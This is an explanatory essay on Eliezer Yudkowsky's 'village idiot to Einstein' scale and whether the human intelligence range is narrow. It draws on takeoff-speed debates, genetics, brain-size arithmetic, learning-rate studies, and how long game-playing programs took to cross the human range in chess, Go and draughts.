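# The narrow human intelligence range claim after years of human-level language models

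## What does the scale from village idiot to Einstein claim?

The village idiot to Einstein scale shows intelligence as a horizontal line. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, drew it for lecture audiences in the 2000s, when he worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The village idiot, a very dull human, is almost next to Albert Einstein on the line. A mouse and a chimpanzee are to the left of both humans, and the line continues far to the right of Einstein. The human range is the distance between the weakest and strongest human performers, on one task or in general. The narrow-range claim is that this range makes up only a small part of the whole scale.

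The claim mattered because people based forecasts on it. If all of humanity occupies a sliver of the line, a machine that has reached the level of the dullest human might pass the cleverest one almost at once, leaving little time to prepare. Language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn by predicting text. They later performed at roughly human level on many tasks for years, and in 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had misjudged how long the passage would take. How much that concession weakens his position depends on what he had originally claimed, which can't be determined from the drawing alone because the line has no units or dates.

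### Two drawings and an objection

In his lectures, Yudkowsky often drew a second line beside this one, showing the scale of intelligence as it looks in everyday life, with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. He published both drawings in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, hosted on the site Read the Sequences. He called the everyday version parochial because people deal socially only with other people, so the dullest and brightest humans they meet seem to be the two ends of intelligence itself. His own version adds the mouse and the chimp, puts all four figures at the left end, and leaves the rest of the line empty.

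The essay also has a third line, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman had noticed that some academics who discussed enhanced humans seemed to picture evenly spaced points on a line, with Einstein above the enhanced human, or "transhuman": mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman, Einstein.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held something close to that view. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right" of Yudkowsky's diagram. Yudkowsky, who had admired Hofstadter since childhood, was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. At twelve he had read about the Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, and he thought something like that belonged at the far right of the scale. He admitted in the same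 essay that reasoning from science fiction is a fallacy, though he thought reading it had helped his imagination.

That reply addresses how far the line extends past Einstein. Hofstadter may instead have objected that the distance from village idiot to Einstein was too short compared with the distance from chimp to village idiot. A reader suggested this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared. The example of a planet-sized computer doesn't address that objection.

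### Three readings of one line

Readers have taken three separate claims from the drawing: one about how much room there is above human intelligence, one about the engineering distance between a dull human and a brilliant one, and one about time. Yudkowsky argues for them in the 2008 essay and in a longer piece, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which circulated as a draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) before becoming a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008).

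The room reading is that intelligence can go vastly further than Einstein. Yudkowsky stated this outright and argued for it mainly by describing the limits of the human brain. He wrote that the brain evolved for chasing deer and arguing over shares of the meat, and that people need full concentration and trillions of firing synapses to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If an important insight takes five minutes to have, a person who is awake sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them in a month, and nobody comes close to that. In the chapter he added an argument from physics. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about a two-millionth of the speed of light. A brain that ran a million times faster would break no physical law, and it would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds.

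From this he concluded that AI is unlikely to stop at human genius. *Plenty of room above us*, a 2011 restatement, argues that human ability is an accident of things like slow neurons and the width of the birth canal, not a "natural plateau". This has no bearing on how fast AI will improve. Even if the scale had no upper limit, machines could still need a century to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

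The engineering reading is that the village idiot's brain and Einstein's are built in nearly the same way, so it would take little further design work to get from a machine like the first man to a machine like the second. Yudkowsky wrote that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that Einstein had at most some minor genetic "engine tweaks". He also wrote that the village idiot is much further in design from a chimpanzee than from Einstein, and that a chimp could not tell the two humans apart.

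His reason for expecting this, in the 2006 draft, comes from genetics. If an adaptation needs ten genes working together and half the population carries each gene, only one individual in 1,024 has the complete set. Natural selection can do very little to favour an adaptation that almost nobody has in working order. So complicated machinery can only evolve when nearly everyone in a species already carries its parts, and what still varies between individuals has to be simple. For example, one robin has smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky applied this to *g*, the statistical factor psychologists derive from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. He wrote that *g* measures "millimeter height differences among a species of giants", and that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba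 to human.

Readers of the blog quickly found weak points. One pointed out that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the list of shared parts would place the mouse close to Einstein too. Another asked what the units were, since Einstein could be 20% smarter than an ordinary person, three times smarter or ten times smarter, depending on the scale. The most useful comment came from Anna Salamon, who distinguished how much design effort it takes to build a mind from how much that mind can accomplish, two quantities that the line combines. She found it obvious that the gap in design effort from chimp to human is far larger than the gaps between humans, because evolution took so much longer to produce it. She found this much less obvious for accomplishment, especially if one counts technological inventions on a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one.

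Yudkowsky accepted the distinction and conceded that his picture was less certain for accomplishment, though he doubted that the two graphs would differ as much as his readers supposed. He replied that he wanted to draw the thing inside a person that produces achievements, and that achievements are a poor guide to it. If one of two identical Einsteins were locked in an asylum while the other did physics, only the second would end up in the history books. If a virus killed so many clever people that the whole population became duller, the next generation would still have physicists, drawn from people who would otherwise have managed a McDonald's. These examples show that a record of achievement can exaggerate a difference in ability, but not by how much. A forecaster who wants to know when machines will do Einstein's work needs the accomplishment scale at least as much as the ability scale.

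The remaining reading, the time reading, is that AI will pass from the village idiot to Einstein in a very short time. The crossing time is the calendar time between AI first matching weak human performers and first beating the best. *My Childhood Role Model* gives no date, duration or rate of progress for this crossing.

The drawing implies a short crossing time only if distance on the line corresponds to the work AI developers have to do, and if they get through that work at a steady or rising pace. Suppose, for illustration, that machines take fifty years to climb from nothing to the village idiot, and that the human range is one six-hundredth as long as the distance they have covered by then. Fifty years is six hundred months, so at a steady pace machines would cross the human range in one month. The crossing takes longer if progress slows when machines reach human level, or if the hard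 steps for engineers are not the ones that were hard for evolution. It can take much longer even if everything Yudkowsky wrote about brains and about the room above humans is true.

### What Yudkowsky wrote about speed

He did make the calculation himself, in the chapter. Its section on how fast AI might improve gives several reasons to expect a sharp jump, and the last is a kind of optical illusion in which everything below a dull human looks simply dumb to us. One can imagine an "AI arrow" that moves steadily up the scale, past mice and chimpanzees, while people go on calling the machines dumb because they can't speak fluently or write scientific papers. Then, in "one month or some similarly short period", the arrow crosses the tiny gap from below the idiot to above Einstein.

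People who cite the passage should include the chapter's next sentence, "I do not think this exact scenario is plausible". His main reason was that he did not expect self-improving AI to advance at a slow, steady pace. He gave no sign of expecting it to take long to get from village idiot to Einstein.

His case for speed rested on a different mechanism, which he took from the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 writing. An AI that is good at designing AI can improve its own design, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. The physicists piled up uranium and graphite slowly, layer by layer. The outcome depended on the average number of new fissions that each fission set off. Below one, any reaction dies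 away. When the pile reached 1.0006, the neutron intensity began to double every two minutes. Yudkowsky concluded that the speed of research is a poor guide to the speed of what it finally produces. He had two further reasons to expect a jump. A modest enlargement of the brain had taken human ancestors from caves to skyscrapers, and a promising prototype might attract the money for a thousand times more computing power.

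None of these arguments requires the human range to be narrow. A chain reaction of self-improvement would also carry an AI quickly across a wide range. Without one, an AI would cross a narrow range quickly only if ordinary research kept up its pace. The chapter discusses the narrow range and self-improvement side by side, and both suggest a quick crossing, which probably explains why readers merged the two ideas.

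Yudkowsky also wrote in the chapter that he assumed large jumps partly because they seemed probable to him and partly because that was the cautious assumption for planning safety work. If slow progress were ever the cautious assumption, he would demand plans that could survive an AI that "lingers at a near-human stage for years or longer". He declined to give narrow confidence intervals on the subject.

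He was less guarded later in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. He predicted a fast and local rise in the ability of some AI, which he called "FOOM", and defined fast as a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He expected the AI to end up far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. Hanson expected gradual progress spread across many developers. Forecasters now use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and call it fast or slow depending on its length.

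A takeoff continues well past Einstein, so if it lasts weeks, the crossing from village idiot to Einstein takes only weeks. The forecast still allows a slow approach beforehand, as Sotala describes in *AI-Foom Debate Summary*. In one path Yudkowsky allowed, researchers who only partly understand minds build a system that does many tasks very well but cannot do AI research. They improve it by hand, fairly smoothly, perhaps all the way to average human ability. Yudkowsky thought this less likely than an explosion but saw nothing that ruled it out. On Sotala's account, his analysis did not seem to allow for programmers continuing to push the system from roughly human to very smart human to mildly superhuman without an explosion. Yudkowsky held that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up". This is about as close as the early texts come to ruling out a slow crossing, and it depends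 on the theory of self-improvement.

Later summaries of Yudkowsky's view differ on how long the crossing would take. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes the older scenario as a small team's system going from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a looser range, from a few hours to a few years depending on the starting point, but not decades. A crossing that took three years would refute Byrnes's version but fit the other. The prediction can't be judged right or wrong unless "fast" is given a number, and the only numbers in Yudkowsky's own early texts are the month and the "weeks or hours".

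### How Bostrom and Urban passed it on

Most people first saw a version of the drawing in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought AI risk to a wide readership. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had co-edited the 2008 volume, credited Yudkowsky and quoted the passage about the arrow. He used the drawing to argue that people underrate progress in machines that are still below human level, and so overestimate how hard the next steps will be.

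Bostrom also gave a view on time, and he defined his terms more carefully than Yudkowsky had. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries, and he thought a slow takeoff unlikely. He compared AI progress to a train that might not slow down at "Humanville Station". This is a form of the time reading, but his moderate category includes a crossing of the human range that takes several years.

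Tim Urban drew the conclusion that *My Childhood Role Model* had left out. In a two-part essay for the blog Wait But Why, which began with *The AI Revolution* (2015), he wrote that because all humans fall within so small a range, an AI that had only just reached the level of the village idiot would suddenly be smarter than Einstein. He added a story in which a machine with the understanding of a four-year-old unifies physics within an hour and becomes superintelligent ninety minutes after that. The essay, which illustrated the scale with cartoons, reached a very large audience, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, later used it as a teaching resource.

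In Urban's version, the rise in intelligence again comes from self-improvement. The blog post *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) quotes a passage from Urban in which a system at village-idiot level improves its own intelligence to about Einstein's level, then makes bigger leaps because an Einstein-level intelligence is now doing the work. Someone who knew the argument only from Urban would reasonably think that the narrow human range and the sudden crossing were a single claim, and that Yudkowsky's drawing depicted it.

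The picture could also change in retelling without anyone objecting. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) explains slow and fast takeoff using a made-up IQ scale as an example, on which rats score 10, chimps 30, the village idiot 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. That puts 50 points between the rat and the village idiot and 140 between the village idiot and Einstein, so an AI that climbed steadily would take nearly three times as long to cover the second gap as the first. This is closer to Hofstadter's scale than to Yudkowsky's. By 2017 the horizontal line of possible minds had become a graph with time on it, and *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, presented Yudkowsky's two lines as rival forecasts of AI progress.

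### Which machine is the arrow?

All of this assumes that an AI has one position on the line at any moment. The ability Yudkowsky had in mind was general intelligence, the capacity that every human has and that lets people handle a wide range of tasks no other species can manage. His 2006 draft distinguished it from *g*, which ranks humans against each other. His village idiot is a weak performer by human standards but has general intelligence in full. He can hold a conversation, learn an unfamiliar job, find his way round a new town and guess what his neighbours are up to. A machine with ability across the full range of things that people can learn to do is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions differ on how much of that range a system must cover and how well it must perform.

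Language models acquire their abilities in a way that the texts of 2006 and 2008 do not discuss. Developers first pretrain a model to predict an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. They then typically apply reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward and needs no human examples to copy. The resulting system can be far above most people at one task and below a child at another. It could write a competent essay years before it could hold down the village idiot's job. Any measure of how long AI takes to get from the village idiot to Einstein starts on the date it reaches the idiot's level, and that date shifts by years depending on which of these two abilities one counts.

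## Do similar brains imply a narrow range of ability?

If the argument from anatomy works, a forecaster can predict that AI will cross the human range quickly without observing any machines. The argument is that all human brains share one design, so it takes little work to get from a weak mind to a strong one, and engineers who build a machine like the village idiot will soon build one like Einstein. Katja Grace set out roughly this argument, then rejected it, in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), written for AI Impacts, a research project on how AI is likely to develop. She wrote that if the argument were right, AI would cross the band of human ability "in a blink" and would never spend years being "employable but cognitively limited".

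Neither she nor Yudkowsky doubts that human brains are alike, and genetic studies have since added some detail. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (2026) cites twin and sibling studies that attribute roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in general intelligence to genetic differences. The largest search for common variants, which are DNA differences that many people carry, covered about 270,000 people and linked 205 places in the genome to intelligence. Common variants together account for about 19% of the variation, through small effects spread over thousands of genes. Geneticists have found many small differences but no piece of machinery that bright people have and others lack, which is close to what Yudkowsky expected from his argument about robins and feathers.

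### A broken copy of a good design

Grace's objection is that clever people may have better copies of the same brain design as dull people, rather than better designs. She asked her readers to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. Some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. An amateur building a car might conclude that once it can do two miles an hour, it will soon be racing. But the slowest car in the yard just has a broken fuel tank, and it already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs, while the amateur's car contains almost none. Grace put the time needed to make them fast at something like an afternoon for the broken car and two centuries for the amateur's.

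Grace extended the argument to dead people. A dead brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead human long ago and did not then quickly pass the living. A reader objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and answered that dull and bright brains must also differ in important ways that their visible structure doesn't reveal. The counterexample works because it shows that closely similar brains can be separated by an enormous engineering distance, but it gives no reason to think that this is true of the village idiot and Einstein.

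The reader who objected about dead brains also asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of one design. Grace replied that the leading AI system is by definition the best design anyone has, and that in a field where people put in great effort, it would be strange for a good design to exist only in broken copies that were easy to fix. Her reply works for a design that engineers already run at full strength, but it is weaker if the design improves when someone spends more on it. If a program runs on a hundredth of the computing power it could use, its owners can improve it by adding more, without inventing anything.

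Her deeper argument comes from evolution. Each generation of humans acquires new mutations, some of which harm the brain. Natural selection removes harmful mutations slowly, so the population always carries some, which biologists call its mutational load. The resulting spread in intelligence depends on how often mutations arise, how much harm the average one does and how strongly selection favours intelligence, but not on how hard it would be to design a better brain. Even a species whose brains were nearly impossible to improve would have dull and bright members, so engineers can't infer from the spread in human intelligence how hard their own next step will be. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* makes the same point with a machine. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would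 improve it.

Geneticists have since measured some of this load. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (2023) used data from about 320,000 adults in the UK Biobank health study. Those who carried more damaging variants in their protein-coding genes had less education, slower reactions and lower scores on a reasoning test. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026) studied 6,495 British children in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*. At age four, rare variants that probably disable a gene were associated with IQ 3.9 times as strongly near the bottom of the IQ range as near the top. The researchers could not detect this difference at age sixteen.

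Early results fit the idea that harmful mutations explain low ability better than high ability. But rare coding variants explain only about 1% of the variation in adult cognitive performance, compared with about 20% for common variants. A large share of the heritability reported in family studies remains unexplained, and some of it may lie in rare variants outside the coding genes. Some common variants may also be slightly harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. Still, nobody has shown that harmful mutations cause most human differences in ability.

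Grace's argument requires only a reasonable chance that breakages alone could produce a wide spread, which would make a wide spread poor evidence about engineering. Anyone using her rocket cars to predict a slow crossing would need that stronger claim, but she made no such prediction in that essay. She concluded there that the similarity of human brains implies very little either way.

### Tenfold gaps and threefold gaps

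The other way to test the argument is to measure how much people's performance differs. AI Impacts collected cases in which the differences are very large. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts also cites a claim of tenfold gaps between computer programmers, but notes that it is disputed. All of these people were good enough to enter their field, so the gaps across the whole population are probably larger.

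If the drawing's scale starts at zero output, a tenfold gap puts the typical researcher only a tenth of the way to the best. AI Impacts concluded that the range between mediocre ability and genius may be many times larger than the range below mediocre. But it noted that such gaps may be uncommon, and that they may come from learning, motivation or a mixture of unrelated skills rather than from general ability.

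Measures of simpler abilities give much smaller gaps. David Wechsler, an American psychologist who later designed the most widely used IQ tests, gathered some ninety large studies in his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*. He took the 2nd and the 999th person out of every thousand and divided the higher measurement by the lower. Stephenson's (1936) review of the book lists some of the results, with ratios of 1.04 for body temperature, 1.28 for height, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a difficult learning test. The ratios rose with the complexity of the ability but seldom went much above three, which is a tiny range on a scale that also includes a mouse and a planet-sized computer.

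The ratios are meaningful only if the measure has a true zero. Someone who sorts no cards has a sorting speed of zero, so it makes sense to call one person two and a half times as fast as another. IQ has no true zero. On the modern scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, people three standard deviations below and above the average score 55 and 145, a ratio of 2.6. If test makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 200 and 800, a ratio of four. Wechsler's ratio of 2.30 for intelligence is therefore meaningless.

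Stephenson, himself a psychologist, found the book's method sound but doubted that its results would hold for mental abilities. On the intelligence test that University College London gave to its applicants, the 2nd and 999th in a thousand scored 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. The test had a time limit, and the weakest candidates seldom finished a question. He wrote that the gap would keep growing with more questions and more time. The same criticism applies to the Putnam, whose questions are so hard that the ratio between the best entrant and the typical one is close to infinite. Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist who studies the genetics of behaviour, makes a more basic objection in Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*. Wechsler took the idea of capacity as volume, like that of a skull or a pair of lungs, and applied it to intelligence. Turkheimer thinks this was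 an important turn in the history of intelligence testing but disagrees with how Wechsler developed it.

Small differences in ability can produce large differences in output. Suppose that scientific output depends on five abilities, such as choosing a problem, having ideas, testing them, persisting and explaining the result, and that their effects multiply. A researcher who is 1.6 times as good as a colleague at each would produce about ten times as much (1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5). Wechsler similarly thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to a vast one in what they produce.

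If this is correct, both sides are partly right. Yudkowsky's drawing would represent people's separate abilities fairly well, but not the work they do with them. Whether AI crosses the human range quickly would depend on how evenly its abilities improve. A modest improvement of 1.6 times in all five abilities at once would take an AI from the typical researcher's output to the best researcher's. But if it remained very bad at testing its ideas, its output would stay low however good it became at the other four.

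### The brain-size arithmetic

Brain size lets us put numbers on the argument from similar brains. A mouse brain has about 75 million neurons and a human brain about 85 billion, roughly 1,130 times as many. Between people, brain size varies with a standard deviation of about 10%. Getting from the mouse to the human takes about 74 successive increases of 10% (log 1,130 / log 1.1). Getting from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's, which is about three times the size, takes about 12, and a doubling takes about 7.

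The 2nd and 999th people in a thousand are about six standard deviations apart. By this estimate, the human range is half as wide as the gap between chimpanzee and human, and a twelfth as wide as the gap between mouse and human. These proportions look much like those on Yudkowsky's line.

The result depends heavily on the 10%. That figure describes brain volume, but the comparison between species uses neurons, so the sum assumes that people with bigger brains have proportionately more neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found little support for this in the only five human brains for which he could obtain both figures. The second lightest had the most neurons and the second heaviest had the fewest. He also calculated that the average human count could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. That uncertainty hardly matters here, since it moves the 74 only to between 70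 and 75. Variation between individuals matters much more. Three studies described in *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) each found people with at least twice as many neurons in the cerebral cortex as others, which would be a freakish spread if the standard deviation were 10%. Some of it must be measurement error. If the true figure were 20%, the distances would shrink by almost half:

| Comparison | Ratio | Distance at 10% | Distance at 20% |
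|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse to human | 1,130 | 74 | 39 |
| Chimpanzee to human | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| One doubling | 2 | 7 | 4 |

With a 20% spread, the human range is as wide as the whole gap between chimpanzee and human.

Differences in brain size also have to be converted into differences in intelligence. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, did this using the correlation between the two in humans, which she took to be about one third. This means that people one standard deviation above average in brain size are, on average, a third of a standard deviation above average in intelligence. By this estimate, doubling brain size, an increase of 7 standard deviations, raises intelligence by roughly 2 standard deviations, or about 30 IQ points.

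A correlation of one third now looks too high. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies covering more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, which would make a doubling worth about 1.7 standard deviations. They thought that selective publication had somewhat inflated even this. A correlation also doesn't show that more brain tissue causes higher intelligence. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (2025) uses genetic variants to estimate the effect in each direction, and reports only 0.13 from the surface area of the cortex to intelligence, compared with 0.31 from intelligence to surface area.

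The conversion from brain size to IQ is not reliable for chimpanzees. The average chimpanzee's brain is 12 standard deviations smaller than the average human's, and multiplying by one third gives an IQ of 40, 4 standard deviations below the human average. The newer correlation gives an IQ of about 57. These results leave almost no gap between chimpanzees and the dullest humans, which contradicts Yudkowsky's drawing, even though the difference in brain size alone supports it. Chimpanzees differ from people in much more than brain volume, and the correlation comes from people whose brains are all of broadly similar size, so there is no reason to expect it to hold seven or twelve standard deviations out. Even within other species, the link is uncertain. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), researchers have found an advantage in guppies bred for larger brains, but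 not in laboratory mice with more neurons.

Grace cautiously inferred from her version of the calculation that an AI might pass through the human range much faster than chess programs did, if its ability grew with hardware as steeply as a brain's seems to grow with size. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, beginners stand at about 800 and the world champion at about 2,800. She estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300 points, partly from a rule of thumb that she called unjustified. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 points from each doubling of hardware. Covering the 2,000 points from beginner to champion would therefore take a brain about 7 doublings and a chess program between 33 and 67. Using the lower correlation reduces the 300 points to about 260, which is still far more than chess programs gained. The weakest step is the assumption that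 a doubled brain would gain what the correlation predicts, which can't be tested directly because no such brain exists.

### Alexander's four explanations

Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw the evidence from AI Impacts that game-playing programs took decades to go from mediocre to world-class. In his 2017 essay on Slate Star Codex, he considered four explanations that might reconcile the two, but none fully satisfied him.

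He first objected that Grace's mutation explanation accounts for variation among humans but not for the larger puzzle, since the difference between a mouse and an average man still seems immeasurably greater than the difference between the average man and Einstein.

Alexander then considered that the brain may be hardware built for other purposes. It does very complicated calculations in milliseconds to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compared this to a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. If she needs a calculator for her homework, she has to make one out of Minecraft blocks, and it will do only a couple of operations a second however powerful the computer is. A weak chess player may be running chess in this slow way, while a master has found a way to use more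 of the real hardware. The human range in chess would then be wide because people differ in how much of the hardware they can use. But the explanation predicts a narrow range in tasks for which brains did evolve. Driving depends on recognising objects and moving among them, and Alexander's impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

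Alexander suggested that perhaps self-driving cars were not really at a human level. They had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or with an animal running into the road, and the average of these abilities happened to fall within the human range. He accepted that this sort of thing happens, but was still surprised that the average landed there so often. A commenter on the essay had a good answer, which was that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a fighting chance. Nobody held contests in compiling spreadsheets, where the computer would easily win, or, in 2017, in political charm, where the person would. This explains why the known comparisons cluster near human level, but not why some of those contests stayed close for decades.

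The last explanation rejects Yudkowsky's line. Humans may be so far beyond every other animal that the variation among them is also huge. Alexander imagined a "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score might then need another fifty to pass Einstein's, even at a steady pace. He compared this with brain size. In a sample of 46 men, the smallest brain measured 1,050 cubic centimetres and the largest 1,500, a difference he judged to be about the same as that between the smallest and a chimpanzee's.

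That comparison subtracts brain sizes. If we divide instead, the largest human brain is 1.4 times the smallest, and the smallest is two to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the gap between the species is much larger than the range among humans. The answer depends on whether we subtract or divide, and nothing about the brain itself shows which is right.

Alexander thought his zoological scale fit the data very well, but he still felt that it couldn't possibly be true. To make it seem less strange, he pointed out that two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium differs from an elephant, because once evolution found a way to make very large animals it could keep going. He also cited the physicist Stephen Hsu, who calculated that genetic engineering taken to its limit could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence.

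He saw good and bad news for AI in this. Machines improving at a steady pace would take a long time to cross the human range in common sense or scientific planning, as they had in chess. But if evolution made humans so much cleverer than other apes so quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. He admitted this did not match the AI progress he knew of, in which each better program took a lot of work. The wide human range is therefore not a safe basis for forecasting either, since it would lengthen the crossing only if machines' progress did not speed up on the way.

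### Learning ability and acquired skill

Much of the disagreement so far comes from comparing people with very different amounts of training. The argument from similar brains is about learning ability, which is how readily a person can acquire a new skill, rather than acquired skill, which is what the person can do today. A chess champion beats a casual player mostly through skill acquired over many thousands of hours of practice. Most people a thousand years ago could not read, and their descendants can, although human brains have hardly changed since. The data from Shockley's laboratories, Putnam scores and chess ratings all reflect both learning ability and training.

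In 2023, Koedinger and colleagues analysed 27 datasets from educational software and reported that students differed a great deal in what they knew at the start but improved at very similar rates with each attempt. *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (2024) supported the finding with larger and more recent samples. In a university chemistry course described in *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025), students' starting knowledge of mathematics was only weakly related to how fast they learned chemistry and more strongly related to how much they practised. A student at the upper quartile in mathematics did about 1,570 exercises, compared with 1,300 for one at the lower quartile. Small differences in practice, repeated over years, could lead people who learn at similar rates to perform very differently.

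The regularity may be partly a product of the method. The critique *Learning Rate Differences Exist* points out that in Koedinger's own data, the student at the 75th percentile learned about 1.5 times as fast as the one at the 25th, measured by gains in accuracy. On a scale that allows for the difficulty of improving an already high score, the difference is about twofold. That is a large gap between two fairly ordinary students, and the extremes must differ by more. In *The "Astonishing Regularity" Revisited*, Lee, Lichand and colleagues (2026) examined how the estimates depend on the number of practice attempts recorded for each student. The number matters because a few attempts provide little evidence that one student learns faster than another, and statistical models of this type then pull everyone's rate towards the average.

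Better evidence for uniform learning comes from simpler tasks. In the four experiments of *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (2025), people learned hidden sequences of movements without being aware of it. Everyone learned, and no one was consistently better at it than the others. The same people differed clearly and reliably in processing speed and in working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds. The basic way neurons adjust to experience may therefore be nearly the same in everyone, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest, while the abilities people use for deliberate reasoning differ. Einstein's advantage was presumably in deliberate reasoning, but none of these studies measured anything like the ability to devise a new theory of physics.

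The distinction also matters for interpreting the history of AI. A reader of Grace's essay on chess suggested imagining a neural network trained to predict general text and then given extra training in British history. It would answer history questions far better after the extra training, and it might take twenty years of AI progress to get from the first score to the second. Those twenty years would be little evidence about the range of general ability, because most of the gap came from the history training. The reader wanted to know how quickly machines cross the human range when their general training improves and their task-specific training stays fixed. Twentieth-century chess programs aren't evidence on this, because they had no general training. Their programmers gave them the rules, some advice about good positions and ever faster computers to search through moves.

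## Did game-playing programs cross the human range quickly?

Chess programs had no general training, but games still provide the longest dated record of machines progressing from weak human performance to the best. AI Impacts compiled much of that record, including the chess and Go figures that Scott Alexander discussed on Slate Star Codex. Games are useful here because players have ratings and their results were usually recorded. But researchers can reasonably disagree by years about when a program first matched a weak human and when one first beat everyone.

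### From beginner to champion

Chess has the best data. On the Elo scale, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win, and a 200-point gap means about three games in four. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that machines took about 49 years to cross the human range, from 1957 to 2006. The starting date comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who rated a 1957 machine at around 800, a beginner's level, and gave no source. Another chart, also without sources, shows a machine rated above 1,000 by about 1950. Katja Grace, who led the work, chose the later date to err on the side of a narrow human range.

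She chose 2006 as the end date, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list and the top human, Garry Kasparov, stood at 2851. She did not use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, because winning one match doesn't make a machine the stronger player overall. Ending at the Deep Blue match instead gives 40 years. Progress was also fairly even. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of ordinary progress. The only notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years.

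Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range. Human players start at 30 kyu and move up to 1 kyu, then through the amateur dan ranks from 1 to 7, and professionals have their own dan ranks from 1 to 9. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the start of the crossing to 1987 at the latest. Early programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ranks, so she relies on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and by a Go wiki. The crossing ended in 2017. That May, AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. Grace again declined to treat a short match as proof, but DeepMind's next version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke, so it was very probably better than any human.

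The dates for English draughts, or checkers, are less certain, because AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia and reports discrepancies there. Arthur Samuel showed his program on television in 1956, and in 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, who won the Connecticut state championship four years later. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer. From 1956 to 1994, the crossing took about 38 years, or at least 33 if Samuel's program was still below beginner level in 1956.

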